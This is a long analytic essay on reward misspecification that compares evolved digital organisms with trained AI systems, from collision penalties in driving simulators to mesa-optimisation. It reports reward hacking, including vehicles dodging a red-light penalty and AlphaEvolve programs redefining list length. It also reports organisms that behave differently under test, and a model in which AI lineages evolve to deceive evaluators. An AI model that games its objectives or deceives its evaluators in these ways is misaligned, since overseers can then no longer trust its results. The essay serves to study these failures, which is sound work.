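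At the start of training, the cars act at random and hit things far more often than they reach their goals. Suppose a car reaches its goal on 5% of trips and gets one penalty on 90% of them. It averages 0.05 − 0.675 = −0.625 points, while a motionless car gets 0. The learning algorithm makes an action less likely when it leads to worse results than expected, as accelerating does here. Cars can therefore learn to stay on the road by freezing, according to Cornelisse and colleagues, who recommend enough random exploration early on for cars to discover the reward for reaching the goal.

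Another remedy is to remove a car when it collides, without a penalty. Random driving then scores at least as well as freezing, and the first accidental successes can guide learning. However, this reward would fail Knox and colleagues' test. A crash and a parked car both earn 0, so a car that crashed on 999 trips out of 1,000 and succeeded on the other would still score higher than a parked one.

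A car trained with a reward that fails the test can still learn to avoid crashes. With the 0.75 penalty, if a collision always kept a car from its goal, driving would score higher than parking even if 57% of trips ended in a collision. Yet after a billion steps of training, an average of 0.44% of the cars in each unfamiliar test scenario collided, and 99.8% reached their goals. Driving safely earned more than driving badly, and the cars had enough experience to learn it. The test is most informative about learners that have not yet learned to drive safely or are unable to.

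When a collision ends the trial, some learners collide instead of freezing. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a robot arm that had to reach a goal among pillars. In preliminary runs where collisions ended the trial, the policy trained without an extra penalty for getting close to pillars came to collide every time. The researchers then let the arm pass through the pillars and deducted 0.2 points for each step it spent inside one.

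The reward function may explain the collapse. At every step, the arm lost points in proportion to its distance from the goal, plus a fixed amount for time. If an arm that rarely reaches the goal has 50 steps left at an average distance of 0.2, it will lose at least 10 points by continuing, but only 0.2 by crashing immediately and ending the trial. Ending a trial at a collision therefore penalizes an agent that would, on average, gain points by continuing, but rewards one that would lose them. It penalized the vehicles evolved by Eraqi and colleagues, which earned a point for each step they survived.

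Changing what happens after a collision can also alter the learned policy, even when the reward stays the same. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) compared robots that restarted after every collision with robots that were allowed a few collisions before restarting. The network, reward and amount of training were identical. The robots allowed a few collisions did better on every measure in both test environments. They got through narrow passages with fewer collisions, while the others often failed there. Continuing after a collision presumably gave them more practice in difficult places.

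Controllers can also become reckless when collisions are tolerated. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) tested controllers from two evolutionary search methods. Agents could normally recover from a collision, though they lost many points. Under this rule, the controller from one method explored an average of 20.4 sectors. When collisions stopped agents permanently, the same controller explored only 11.5. The other method's controller kept further from obstacles and explored 13.6 under the stricter rule. The first controller might have become more careful if it had evolved under the stricter rule, but it was not retrained.

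*Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) comes closest to the fly experiment's design. It trained a simulated car to recover from a skid and avoid an obstacle, changing one reward weight at a time. Raising the safety weight to 1.2, the highest value tested, reduced the success rate, which the paper attributes to excessive caution. Cutting the progress weight also reduced the success rate, but the largest drop came from cutting the weight on terms that help stabilise the car. Balancing progress against collisions was therefore not enough for this task.

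Designers can also reward an intermediate skill. In *HiCrowd* (2026), robots learned to cross crowds faster when they earned extra reward for following people who were already moving. The complete system froze less often, but it also included a separate motion planner, so the extra reward may not explain all of the improvement.

### Many collision penalties in one network

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, varied the collision penalty across a whole population of learners. They trained simulated vehicles on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Each vehicle received 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint, and had up to eight waypoints to reach. Its penalty for hitting another vehicle was

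penalty = C × (1 + 0.1v)

where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 m per second, a vehicle with C = 1 lost 2 points in a collision, as much as it could earn from all eight waypoints. A vehicle with C = 0.05 lost 0.1 points, less than half a waypoint's worth. One network controlled every vehicle and received the vehicle's own C as an input, so it could learn to drive cautiously for some values and recklessly for others.

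Pairs of vehicles that both had C below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one vehicle had C below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, but only 19% of random pairs would include such a vehicle. Pairs with at least one such vehicle therefore collided about four times as often as other pairs. Raising a separate penalty for hitting the edge of the road made a difference only up to about 0.25.

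These vehicles responded to the penalty more gradually than the flies did. A likely reason is that the network learned from vehicles with every penalty at once. Reckless vehicles kept driving and supplied experience that the network could use to drive cautious ones. Each fly population had only one penalty and had to discover careful walking by itself. Sisask and colleagues also gave a small reward for moving faster than 2.5 m per second.

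In tests on the CARLA simulator, vehicles with the maximum penalties still became blocked in 17% of scenarios. Some pulled out to overtake, met an oncoming car and stopped, and neither car gave way. Others stopped in tight turns although they had room to continue. Sisask and colleagues suspect that these turns were unlike any in the training map, so the penalties may not have caused these stops.

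The network also learned to exploit the red-light penalty. Vehicles lost points for crossing a stop line while its traffic light was red, but each line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some vehicles drove around it in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and classed about 16% as reward hacking. Most of the others arose because CARLA and the training simulator used different rules for when a vehicle had run a red light. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for driving through a junction on red, whether or not the vehicle crosses a stop line.

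Other behaviour looked lawful but had a different basis. No vehicles collided in 63 constructed encounters at junctions and roundabouts, where two vehicles would have hit each other if both had kept going. But the vehicle on the main road, which had priority, gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines from the vehicles changed which one gave way in only one encounter. Like Seth's low-noise robots, which returned to their charger without looking for it, the vehicles behaved well without using the cue an observer might think guided them.

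### How experts choose rewards

Designers usually adjust a reward function until the agent behaves acceptably. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences in a small grid world.

An agent lives for 200 steps in an environment with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. A designer writes a reward function by giving a number to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

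Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. They then changed the discount factor, which determines how much less a delayed reward counts than an immediate one. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. One function, which gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise, produced true scores at least four times higher at 0.8 than at 0.99. Rankings of 107 functions also differed greatly between learning algorithms. A reward function can therefore suit one learner and fail with another, just as the same fitness scores can produce different results under roulette-wheel selection and tournament selection.

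The researchers also asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, to design a reward for this task. With food and water close together, 83% of the final reward functions had the correct optimal policy. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47% did, so 53% of the participants had written a reward that failed in at least one layout. Rewarding the agent only for not being hungry would have worked, but 97% added other rewards or penalties.

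One participant set rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. These rewards rank the states sensibly, but the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. An agent at the water is hungry but usually not thirsty, so it averages nearly 0.2 points per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away. An agent that gets there without becoming thirsty earns 2.7 points on the way and about 10 while eating, then loses 9 on the thirsty walk back. That totals about 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. More than 60% of trips earn less, because the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food.

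The motionless flies were stuck on one strategy when another would have scored higher. Here, drinking forever is the highest-scoring strategy, so a better learner would only find it more reliably. Booth and colleagues trace such mistakes to how people choose reward values. Most participants (83%) judged how good each state was by itself, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up over time.

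The study also found that 15 of 22 participants had overfitted their reward, meaning they had rejected a function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is broad, because participants only needed a reward that worked with the algorithm they had chosen. The study covered only one simple task.

Designers still tune rewards by results. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) lists penalties of 4 points for hitting a wall, 3 for a pedestrian and 2 for other obstacles. The designers chose these weights because they worked in simulation, where success meant keeping up speed with few collisions. They presumably do not think hitting a wall is worse than hitting a person, even though the reward penalises it more.

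Some newer methods reduce the guesswork in reward design. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward function matches a person's preferences between sets of behaviour. The measure extends the comparison of crashed and parked cars to many cases, but it is only as reliable as the preferences people supply. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) generates reward functions for a racing game automatically. The generated terms mostly covered the same things as the hand-written ones: progress, collisions, leaving the track and passing. Automation may still find better weights for these terms.

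### More capable learners and worse results

A more capable learner may do more harm when it pursues a slightly wrong reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, insulin treatment and the video game Riverraid. In each setting they defined a true reward, then trained agents on proxies that differed from it, nine in total. They varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

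In five of the nine cases, agents reached high proxy rewards but low true rewards. In four of these, behaviour changed suddenly once the network passed a certain size, a change Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

One transition involved cars joining a motorway. The true reward favoured short journey times, while the proxy measured the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the others a little, whereas larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road.

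Suppose there are 20 cars, and one car merging slows them all from 20 to 18 metres per second, so the average speed is 18. If the merging car stops instead, the other 19 keep driving at 20 and the average is 19. This improves the proxy, average speed, but the driver of the stopped car never gets home. The flies also stood still, but here the stationary car raises the score by letting the other cars go faster.

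The kind of error seemed to matter. Proxies that measured the right things with the wrong weights caused misalignment in one case out of four. Proxies that replaced or left out something important caused it in three out of four, as did the one proxy that monitored only part of the road. These numbers are too small to support a general rule, and they depend on how the researchers increased capability. In Riverraid, training longer on one badly weighted proxy eventually lowered the true reward, even though using larger networks had not.

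Another Riverraid proxy rewarded agents for surviving while shooting little. Larger networks generally flew better and also scored more points in the game, so the proxy worked. But some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level while time passed, which earned them a high proxy reward without flying.

Not all later results fit the idea that capability makes exploits worse. Sisask and colleagues modelled their vehicles on Gigaflow, whose network is about ten times larger than theirs. As far as they know, Gigaflow used a very similar traffic-light reward, yet it committed very few red-light violations. The two systems also differed in their maps and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size, but it does show that a learner need not exploit a loophole in its reward.

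### Language models and evolved programs

Dharna and colleagues, whose NetHack example appeared earlier, collected 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in learning systems, 16 of them with new first-hand accounts from the researchers involved. In one, a game-playing agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game, which made it appear to have succeeded. The collection mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a model would misbehave. Like the earlier collection on digital evolution, it shows that such behaviour can occur but doesn't measure how often.

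Dharna and colleagues argue that training on internet-scale data has not removed such problems and can make them worse. They cite Pourcel and colleagues (2024) on language models that manipulated a labelling system to make their performance look better. Pan and colleagues describe an older experiment, from 2020, in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model to write summaries that a second, learned model would rate highly. When they optimised those ratings too far, human judges found the summaries worse.

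AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, combines language models with evolution. A user supplies a problem description, a starting program and a function that scores programs. Language models propose changes to the code in place of random mutation, but the scoring function still determines which programs the system builds on. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months.

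Reward hacks were common. One AlphaEvolve user reported a program that defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. If the evaluation function scored programs by the length of the list of points they returned, such a program could return three points in a list with a reported length of 1,000. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, but this exploit works by changing the output that the function measures. Like the GenProg program that deleted the files of correct answers, it undermines the measurement without solving the problem.

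Before a long run, Bäuerle and colleagues let users test their set-up on a small scale and have it checked for weaknesses by a critique agent, a language model with a list of known exploits. They report that the agent was good at catching common reward hacks, but that new ones still emerged during evolution. One user said that apparent progress had often turned out to be cheating. Users frequently ran short experiments first, inspected pictures of the results as well as the scores, and restarted with a revised evaluation function.

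Bäuerle and colleagues do not count how many experiments contained exploits or how many the critique agent prevented, and they acknowledge that evidence that their tools work is limited. The users were also experts who could recognise false results in their own field. People without that knowledge might have accepted more of them.

The mathematicians also ran into the bootstrap problem. One wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible, but the score didn't show whether the search was getting closer to a better answer. The mathematician and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges, with a high penalty for each edge missed. The mathematician warned that, in this kind of problem, a solution that works for 99% of the edges can be very different from one that works for all of them. Partial credit might therefore lead the search to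 solutions that miss only a few edges but can't be fixed with small changes.

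## How far results from evolved organisms carry over to trained AI systems

Exploits appear in both evolved creatures and trained systems. To infer from the evolved cases that a learning system will exploit its objective, we would need to know that exploits are common as well as memorable, and that they come from the score itself rather than from mutation, the selection rule or the simulated world. The stronger conclusion that a trained system will have the wrong goals also requires a link between the training objective and the goals of the resulting system.

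### From anecdotes to rates

Lehman and colleagues write that the diversity of their anecdotes highlights how "common and widespread" surprises are in digital evolution. The collection covers the work of more than 50 researchers on very different systems, which is good evidence that surprises are widespread. It is weaker evidence that they are common, because a hundred stories could come from exploits in half of 200 runs or in 1% of 10,000 runs. The organisers asked for anecdotes, so the collection excluded runs that went as planned and exploits that the experimenter had foreseen and prevented.

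The collection probably makes exploits look more frequent than they are. Journals probably make them look less frequent, because many exploits never reach them. Combining the two sources doesn't show the true frequency, since neither records how many runs there were.

Replicate runs give an estimate of how often a behaviour evolves. Grabowski and colleagues' step counter evolved in one of 50 populations, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.05% and 11%. Even with 20 replicates, a behaviour that evolves in 14% of runs has a 5% chance of never appearing.

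Measuring how often a behaviour evolves at one setting doesn't show why it evolves that often, however many replicates are run. In the fly experiment, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami changed only the penalty, so they could attribute the differences between settings to it. They also plotted all 20 replicates at each of the five penalties, including the three at which the rule never evolved. For each replicate, they averaged the last 1,000 generations along the line of descent to smooth out fluctuations. If they had described only their best fly, readers might have concluded that penalising collisions reliably produces careful walkers.

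But these rates apply only to that experiment, because all the replicates shared one eye, one kind of encounter and one formula. Estimating rates for AI systems would require a sample of the objectives that designers actually write. Knox and colleagues tested nine published reward functions, which is closer to such a sample than any collection of anecdotes, but they examined which outcomes the functions favoured, not what agents learned.

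### Lifetime totals and single actions

Comparing the scores of the unwanted and intended behaviours can often show whether the objective is the problem. If the unwanted behaviour scores at least as high, the objective allows or favours it, and better optimisation won't remove it. Booth and colleagues' agent that drinks forever is an example. If the unwanted behaviour scores lower, the search got stuck, and the explanation has to include how the search works. The motionless flies are an example of this, since careful walking would have scored higher at every penalty.

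Selection and reinforcement learning can get stuck at different local optima. If a mutation improves a fly's response to objects on its left but spoils its response to objects on its right, selection can act only on the net effect. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses feedback on individual actions, so it can strengthen one response and weaken the other. It may therefore escape some local optima where an evolving population would remain stuck.

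Selection can have the advantage when rewards are delayed, because it counts a point at the end of a life as fully as one at the beginning. Most reinforcement learners discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a point 100 steps away is worth 0.37 now, and with a factor of 0.8 it is worth practically nothing. A learner may therefore fail to learn a behaviour that takes a long time to set up, whether that behaviour is useful or an exploit.

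Adding a constant to the score can also affect evolved organisms and trained systems differently. Adding one to every organism's total weakens roulette-wheel selection but not tournament selection, so this effect comes from the selection method. Adding a constant to a learner's reward at every step doesn't change its best policy if all trials have the same length. If trials can end early, subtracting a constant at every step can make ending them worthwhile, which may have helped cause the robot arm to learn to crash. This effect comes from the objective, so it would also change the ranking of evolved organisms whose lives can end early.

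### Survival of the flattest

Mutation can also favour a strategy for a property that the score doesn't measure. A strategy lasts longer if random changes to the genome rarely ruin it.

*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) reports an experiment with self-copying programs. The researchers evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors in identical environments, but gave one population four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the main program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) reports that it was more than ten times as fast in two of those pairs.

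The researchers then let the two programs in each of the 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the fast copier won at low rates and the slow one won at high rates. Wilke and Adami explain this with a simple model in which every mutation is either harmless or fatal:

growth rate = s × e^(−αμ)

Here s is copying speed, μ is the average number of mutations per offspring, and α is the share of mutations that are fatal. Suppose one program copies itself 10% faster than another, but 40% of its mutations are fatal, compared with 20% of the slower program's. The faster program wins if μ is below 0.48. Above that, it loses so many offspring to fatal mutations that the slower one takes over.

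The effect is called "survival of the flattest" because biologists picture fitness as height on a landscape where similar genomes lie close together. The fast copier sits on a tall, narrow peak and the slow one on a lower, flatter hill, where small genetic changes do little harm. In Edlund and Adami, *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, programs adapted to a high mutation rate until, in many cases, up to 30% of mutations had no effect.

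Something similar may have happened to the flies. A fly's genome had 5,000 numbers, each with a 0.5% chance of changing in each generation, so an offspring differed from its parent in about 25 places. Most of these changes probably fell in parts of the genome that did nothing. But if careful walking depended on 100 of the numbers, and changing any one of them ruined it, only 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, of a careful fly's offspring would also be careful. A motionless fly needs no working genes, so nearly all its offspring would be motionless too.

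The table combines this with the earlier assumption that the program raised all scores until a constant walker had zero.

| Penalty ratio | Adjusted score, motionless | Adjusted score, careful | Offspring of a careful fly for each one of a motionless fly | Of these, still careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 135 | 2.70 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 150 | 235 | 1.57 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 400 | 485 | 1.21 | 0.73 |

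When the last figure is below 1, careful flies lose ground to motionless ones despite their higher score. The switch falls between ratios 3 and 5, as it did in the experiment. This match is only suggestive, because the figure of 100 is invented (anything from 90 to 198 gives the same switch) and the real adjustment is unknown. Still, it affects how to test the earlier explanations. If an experimenter placed careful flies in a population at ratio 10 and they died out, the experimenter would need to repeat the test with a lower mutation rate before blaming the penalty.

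A trained network has no offspring, so this kind of loss doesn't occur in ordinary training. Training has other sources of randomness, which might also favour robust solutions, but competition between self-copying programs doesn't show whether they do.

| Finding | What it depends on | Would a learner with the same objective do it? |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle rotates on the spot to avoid collisions | The score, which gives nothing for getting anywhere | Probably, if it has room to turn |
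| Flies stand still under a heavy penalty | The difficulty of reaching a better strategy, and perhaps mutation and the roulette wheel | Perhaps early on, less likely with enough exploration |
| Slow copiers replace fast ones | Copying errors | No |
| Tall creatures fall over instead of walking | The score, and bodies that can evolve | Only if it can also change its body |

### Simulations as evidence

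Evolved behaviour depends on the experimenter's decisions about the body, sensors and environment as well as on the fitness formula. Sims's creatures could benefit from falling over only because they could grow tall. The choice of sensors matters as much as the choice of body. Bullock's *In Defense of the Abstracted Animat* describes a foraging task that requires memory in one agent but not in another that has live satellite pictures of the area. In the fly study, removing the ability to turn ended circling, and the researchers also arranged the encounters so that the warning was always right.

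Artificial life researchers disagree about what simulations of evolution can establish, and Bullock describes several of their positions in *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds*. Ray and others treat digital organisms almost as another kingdom of life, which scientists can observe as naturalists do. The philosopher Mark Bedau regards simulations as models, but argues that suitable ones can settle empirical questions, such as whether life on Earth would turn out much the same if its history ran again. In *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000) argue that simulations work like thought experiments, except that it is not obvious how their consequences follow from their premises.

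On this view, interpreting a simulation's results is half the work. Someone who solves a set of equations may learn that a strategy is stable whenever a is less than b, while someone who simulates the same problem has to recover that relationship from a mass of data points. Bullock thinks computers make interpretation easy to neglect because they let people build worlds they do not understand. Exploring such a world feels like doing an experiment, but Bullock thinks it can only test and improve ideas, not supply facts about nature.

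Webb, who builds robot models of animal behaviour, wants models to stay closer to biology and argues that researchers cannot assume a model is general, though general principles may emerge from studying specific cases. Noble and de Pinedo's *Iguana modelling is not the only game in town* summarises Webb's later criticism of work on invented animals, which holds that a modeller should have a real target system in mind and a hypothesis about how it works. The fly study meets that standard fairly well, since it concerns a real species and a specific hypothesis. Most of the famous exploits don't meet it, because the creatures were not models of anything.

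Noble and de Pinedo agree with Webb that a simulation is a model and not a new form of life, but they defend abstract models. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, John von Neumann worked out that a machine able to copy itself must use key parts of its structure both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. This anticipated the discovery of how DNA works, although von Neumann's machine represented no particular organism. Bullock's example is the Hawk–Dove game, in which aggressive animals can invade a peaceful population that settles disputes with little harm. Biologists have learned about cooperation from the game, although it doesn't describe any species.

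Husbands (2009), in *Never Mind the Iguana, What About the Tortoise?*, adds that models can serve as existence proofs, which refute or cast doubt on claims about what is necessary. Evolved organisms suit this use well. A single creature that topples over instead of walking disproves the claim that a reward for speed guarantees walking. A second such creature adds much less, and Noble and de Pinedo similarly complain that some researchers keep rediscovering the same principles.

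Whether a simulation is a model or a real case also depends on the question. Simulated flies are models of real flies, so Webb's demands apply to any conclusion about *Drosophila*. For questions about selection under a formula, the simulation is a real case, because the program did select. Lehman and colleagues similarly describe digital evolution as a real instance of evolution. If someone uses the same flies to predict what a trained car will do, the flies are models again, this time of a system that a different process produced.

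### Cheating, deception and surprise

Descriptions of exploits often suggest motives. Lehman and colleagues compare evolution to a genie that grants the letter of a wish, and write of it "outsmarting" researchers, though they also state that evolution lacks foresight and intention. Ofria's organisms stopped copying themselves when they received the inputs that marked a test. They needed only this response to the inputs, though they seem to be hiding their speed from an inspector. Among fast copiers, the test removed only those that lacked the response.

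Saying that an organism "understood" the test leads readers to expect that it might recognise the test in a new form. But an organism with a fixed response would be detected as soon as the test inputs changed, until another response evolved.

Surprise is a poor guide as well, because it depends on the observer. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, nevertheless make it part of a test for emergent behaviour. They worried that researchers were using "emergent" for anything unexpected and then not looking for its cause. Their test, modelled on Alan Turing's test for intelligence, has three conditions:

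- Design: the designer describes the system in terms of local interactions between its parts.
- Observation: an observer who knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system in a different language.
- Surprise: the observer cannot easily see how the local interactions cause that behaviour.

Simulated wasps pass the test for emergence. Each wasp places bricks according to the bricks immediately around it, and the colony builds structures strikingly like real nests. A robot that follows walls because it seeks walls and avoids obstacles fails, since anyone who knows the two rules can predict the result. Simulated birds that flock by following three steering rules passed in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues suggest that they may no longer pass because the technique has become so familiar.

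By this test, the rotation of Eraqi and colleagues' vehicle might have been emergent when they first saw it, but not after someone had done the arithmetic. The vehicle rotates either way, so the test is unsuitable for judging what an AI system might do. The robotics researcher Luc Steels defines emergence in a way that depends less on surprise. He calls behaviour emergent if describing it requires categories that are not needed to describe the components. The wall-following robot's behaviour meets this definition, because the robot neither senses its distance from the wall nor uses it as a category.

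Ronald and colleagues also mention a variation in which researchers write down their expectations before running the system. This would help with anecdotes, because a researcher who predicted the outcomes of 50 runs and was wrong about six could report a rate of surprise, and could not revise the predictions in hindsight.

### Scores and goals

Selecting organisms for a score doesn't make that score their goal. The simulated flies' score existed only in the program that chose the parents. Even Ackley and Littman's agents, which inherited a way of judging their own situation, learned to pursue what that judgement rated highly rather than more offspring.

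A well-known argument about AI starts from the same gap in humans. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people came to want things such as food, sex and companionship. In new circumstances those goals stopped serving reproduction, and many people now use contraception. Training might likewise produce an AI system whose goals match the training objective only under training conditions.

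Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave researchers a vocabulary for this concern. They call the learning algorithm the base optimiser. If the trained system also searches for ways to achieve some objective, it is a mesa-optimiser. Inner alignment is the problem of making its objective match the one the programmers specified. In the extreme case, deceptive alignment, a capable system with a different objective learns to behave as if it were aligned. They thought that the systems of the time did not contain dangerous mesa-optimisers, and that researchers understood very little about when training would produce one.

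Evolved exploits are weak evidence for this argument because they involve nearly the opposite failure. The rotating vehicle did extremely well on a score its designers had written badly, whereas a person who uses contraception does badly by the standard of natural selection. A perfect reward function would eliminate the first problem but could leave the second unchanged.

One objection to comparing evolution with training is that they change different things. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes a related prediction, that AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead as human capabilities did. Pope argues that animals take many billions of learning steps in a generation, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Selection then slightly shifts the balance of inherited traits. Once humans could pass on what they had learned, they advanced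 much faster than evolution had. Training directly adjusts the network that acts and keeps the results, so it has no comparable loss of learning to fix.

Critics dispute Pope's account of evolutionary history and the conclusion that evolution is no evidence at all. They argue that a historical case can be relevant even if we can explain it, and that forecasters who consistently dismissed cases they could explain would have to discard most of their comparisons.

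The same difference weakens the argument about goals. Genes build a brain that finds some things rewarding, and a person develops adult desires by learning from those rewards. In AI training, the designer's reward function does the job of the inborn rewards, so training may be closer to a human lifetime than to evolution. The training objective would then correspond to something like sweetness or pain, which people respond to, rather than to the number of descendants, which they never experience as a reward.

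A learner's goals can still differ from its reward. People learn to care about things other than reward, and many would refuse a drug that they knew to be intensely pleasurable. But human evolution is a single run of a process that differs from training in the respects that matter most here, so we can't infer from it how often this will happen in AI systems.

### Selection among AI systems that design their successors

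The comparison with evolution becomes closer if AI systems design new AI systems and people give more computing power to the successful ones. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this process as an endlessly branching tree of programs. Each program proposes successors with probabilities that depend on how it works, and people cannot control those probabilities. People control fitness, which in the model is the computing power they allocate to a program's descendants. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas a program may design a successor quite unlike itself, and the lineage never returns to an earlier design.

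Fitness can fall forever in this model if every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself. Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean, across generations, of the average fitness of a program's descendants. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 3 and 1 has an exponent of √3, or about 1.73. It eventually loses to a lineage with a steady fitness of 2, although both have an ordinary average of 2.

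Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy. This second assumption is called η-locking. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original program and only ever copies itself, so it preserves whatever fitness the lineage has already reached. A weaker condition, that each program has at least that chance of producing a successor as fit as itself, isn't enough, because average fitness can then keep rising and falling.

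Harris then supposes that people reward programs partly for real capability and partly for successfully deceiving evaluators:

fitness = capability + deception

The two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Under the same two assumptions, both reach their highest possible values.

For example, suppose a program's fitness is the sum of up to 10 points for capability and up to 3 for deception. A deceptive program with 8 points for capability and 3 for deception has a fitness of 11, so it outcompetes an honest one with 10 for capability. If both copy themselves unchanged, the deceptive lineage is about 117 times as large as the honest one after 50 generations. Once programs with 10 points for capability and 3 for deception appear, they eventually replace both, so people get the most capable programs possible but also the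 most deceptive.

The outcome would be worse if the two qualities conflicted. Suppose a program with 3 points for deception could never exceed 8 for capability, and no other combination added up to more than 11. Selection would then favour the less capable program. The independence assumption rules this out.

"Deception" here means behaviour that increases fitness by misleading evaluators. It requires no intention, and Harris considers it unhelpful to attribute intentions to the programs in this setting. The result resembles the earlier proxy cases, with human approval standing in for usefulness.

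Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving people, but Harris acknowledges that reward hacking could continue. The GenProg program that deleted the answer files and the AlphaEvolve program that redefined "length" both beat automatic tests. High average fitness also does not guarantee safety if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, even when such programs make up a shrinking share of the population.

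The model leaves out communication between programs, the merging of their code and any response to what people do. It also keeps the fitness function fixed, whereas real evaluators who discovered a deception could withdraw computing power from the programs responsible. That would favour programs whose deception was harder to discover.
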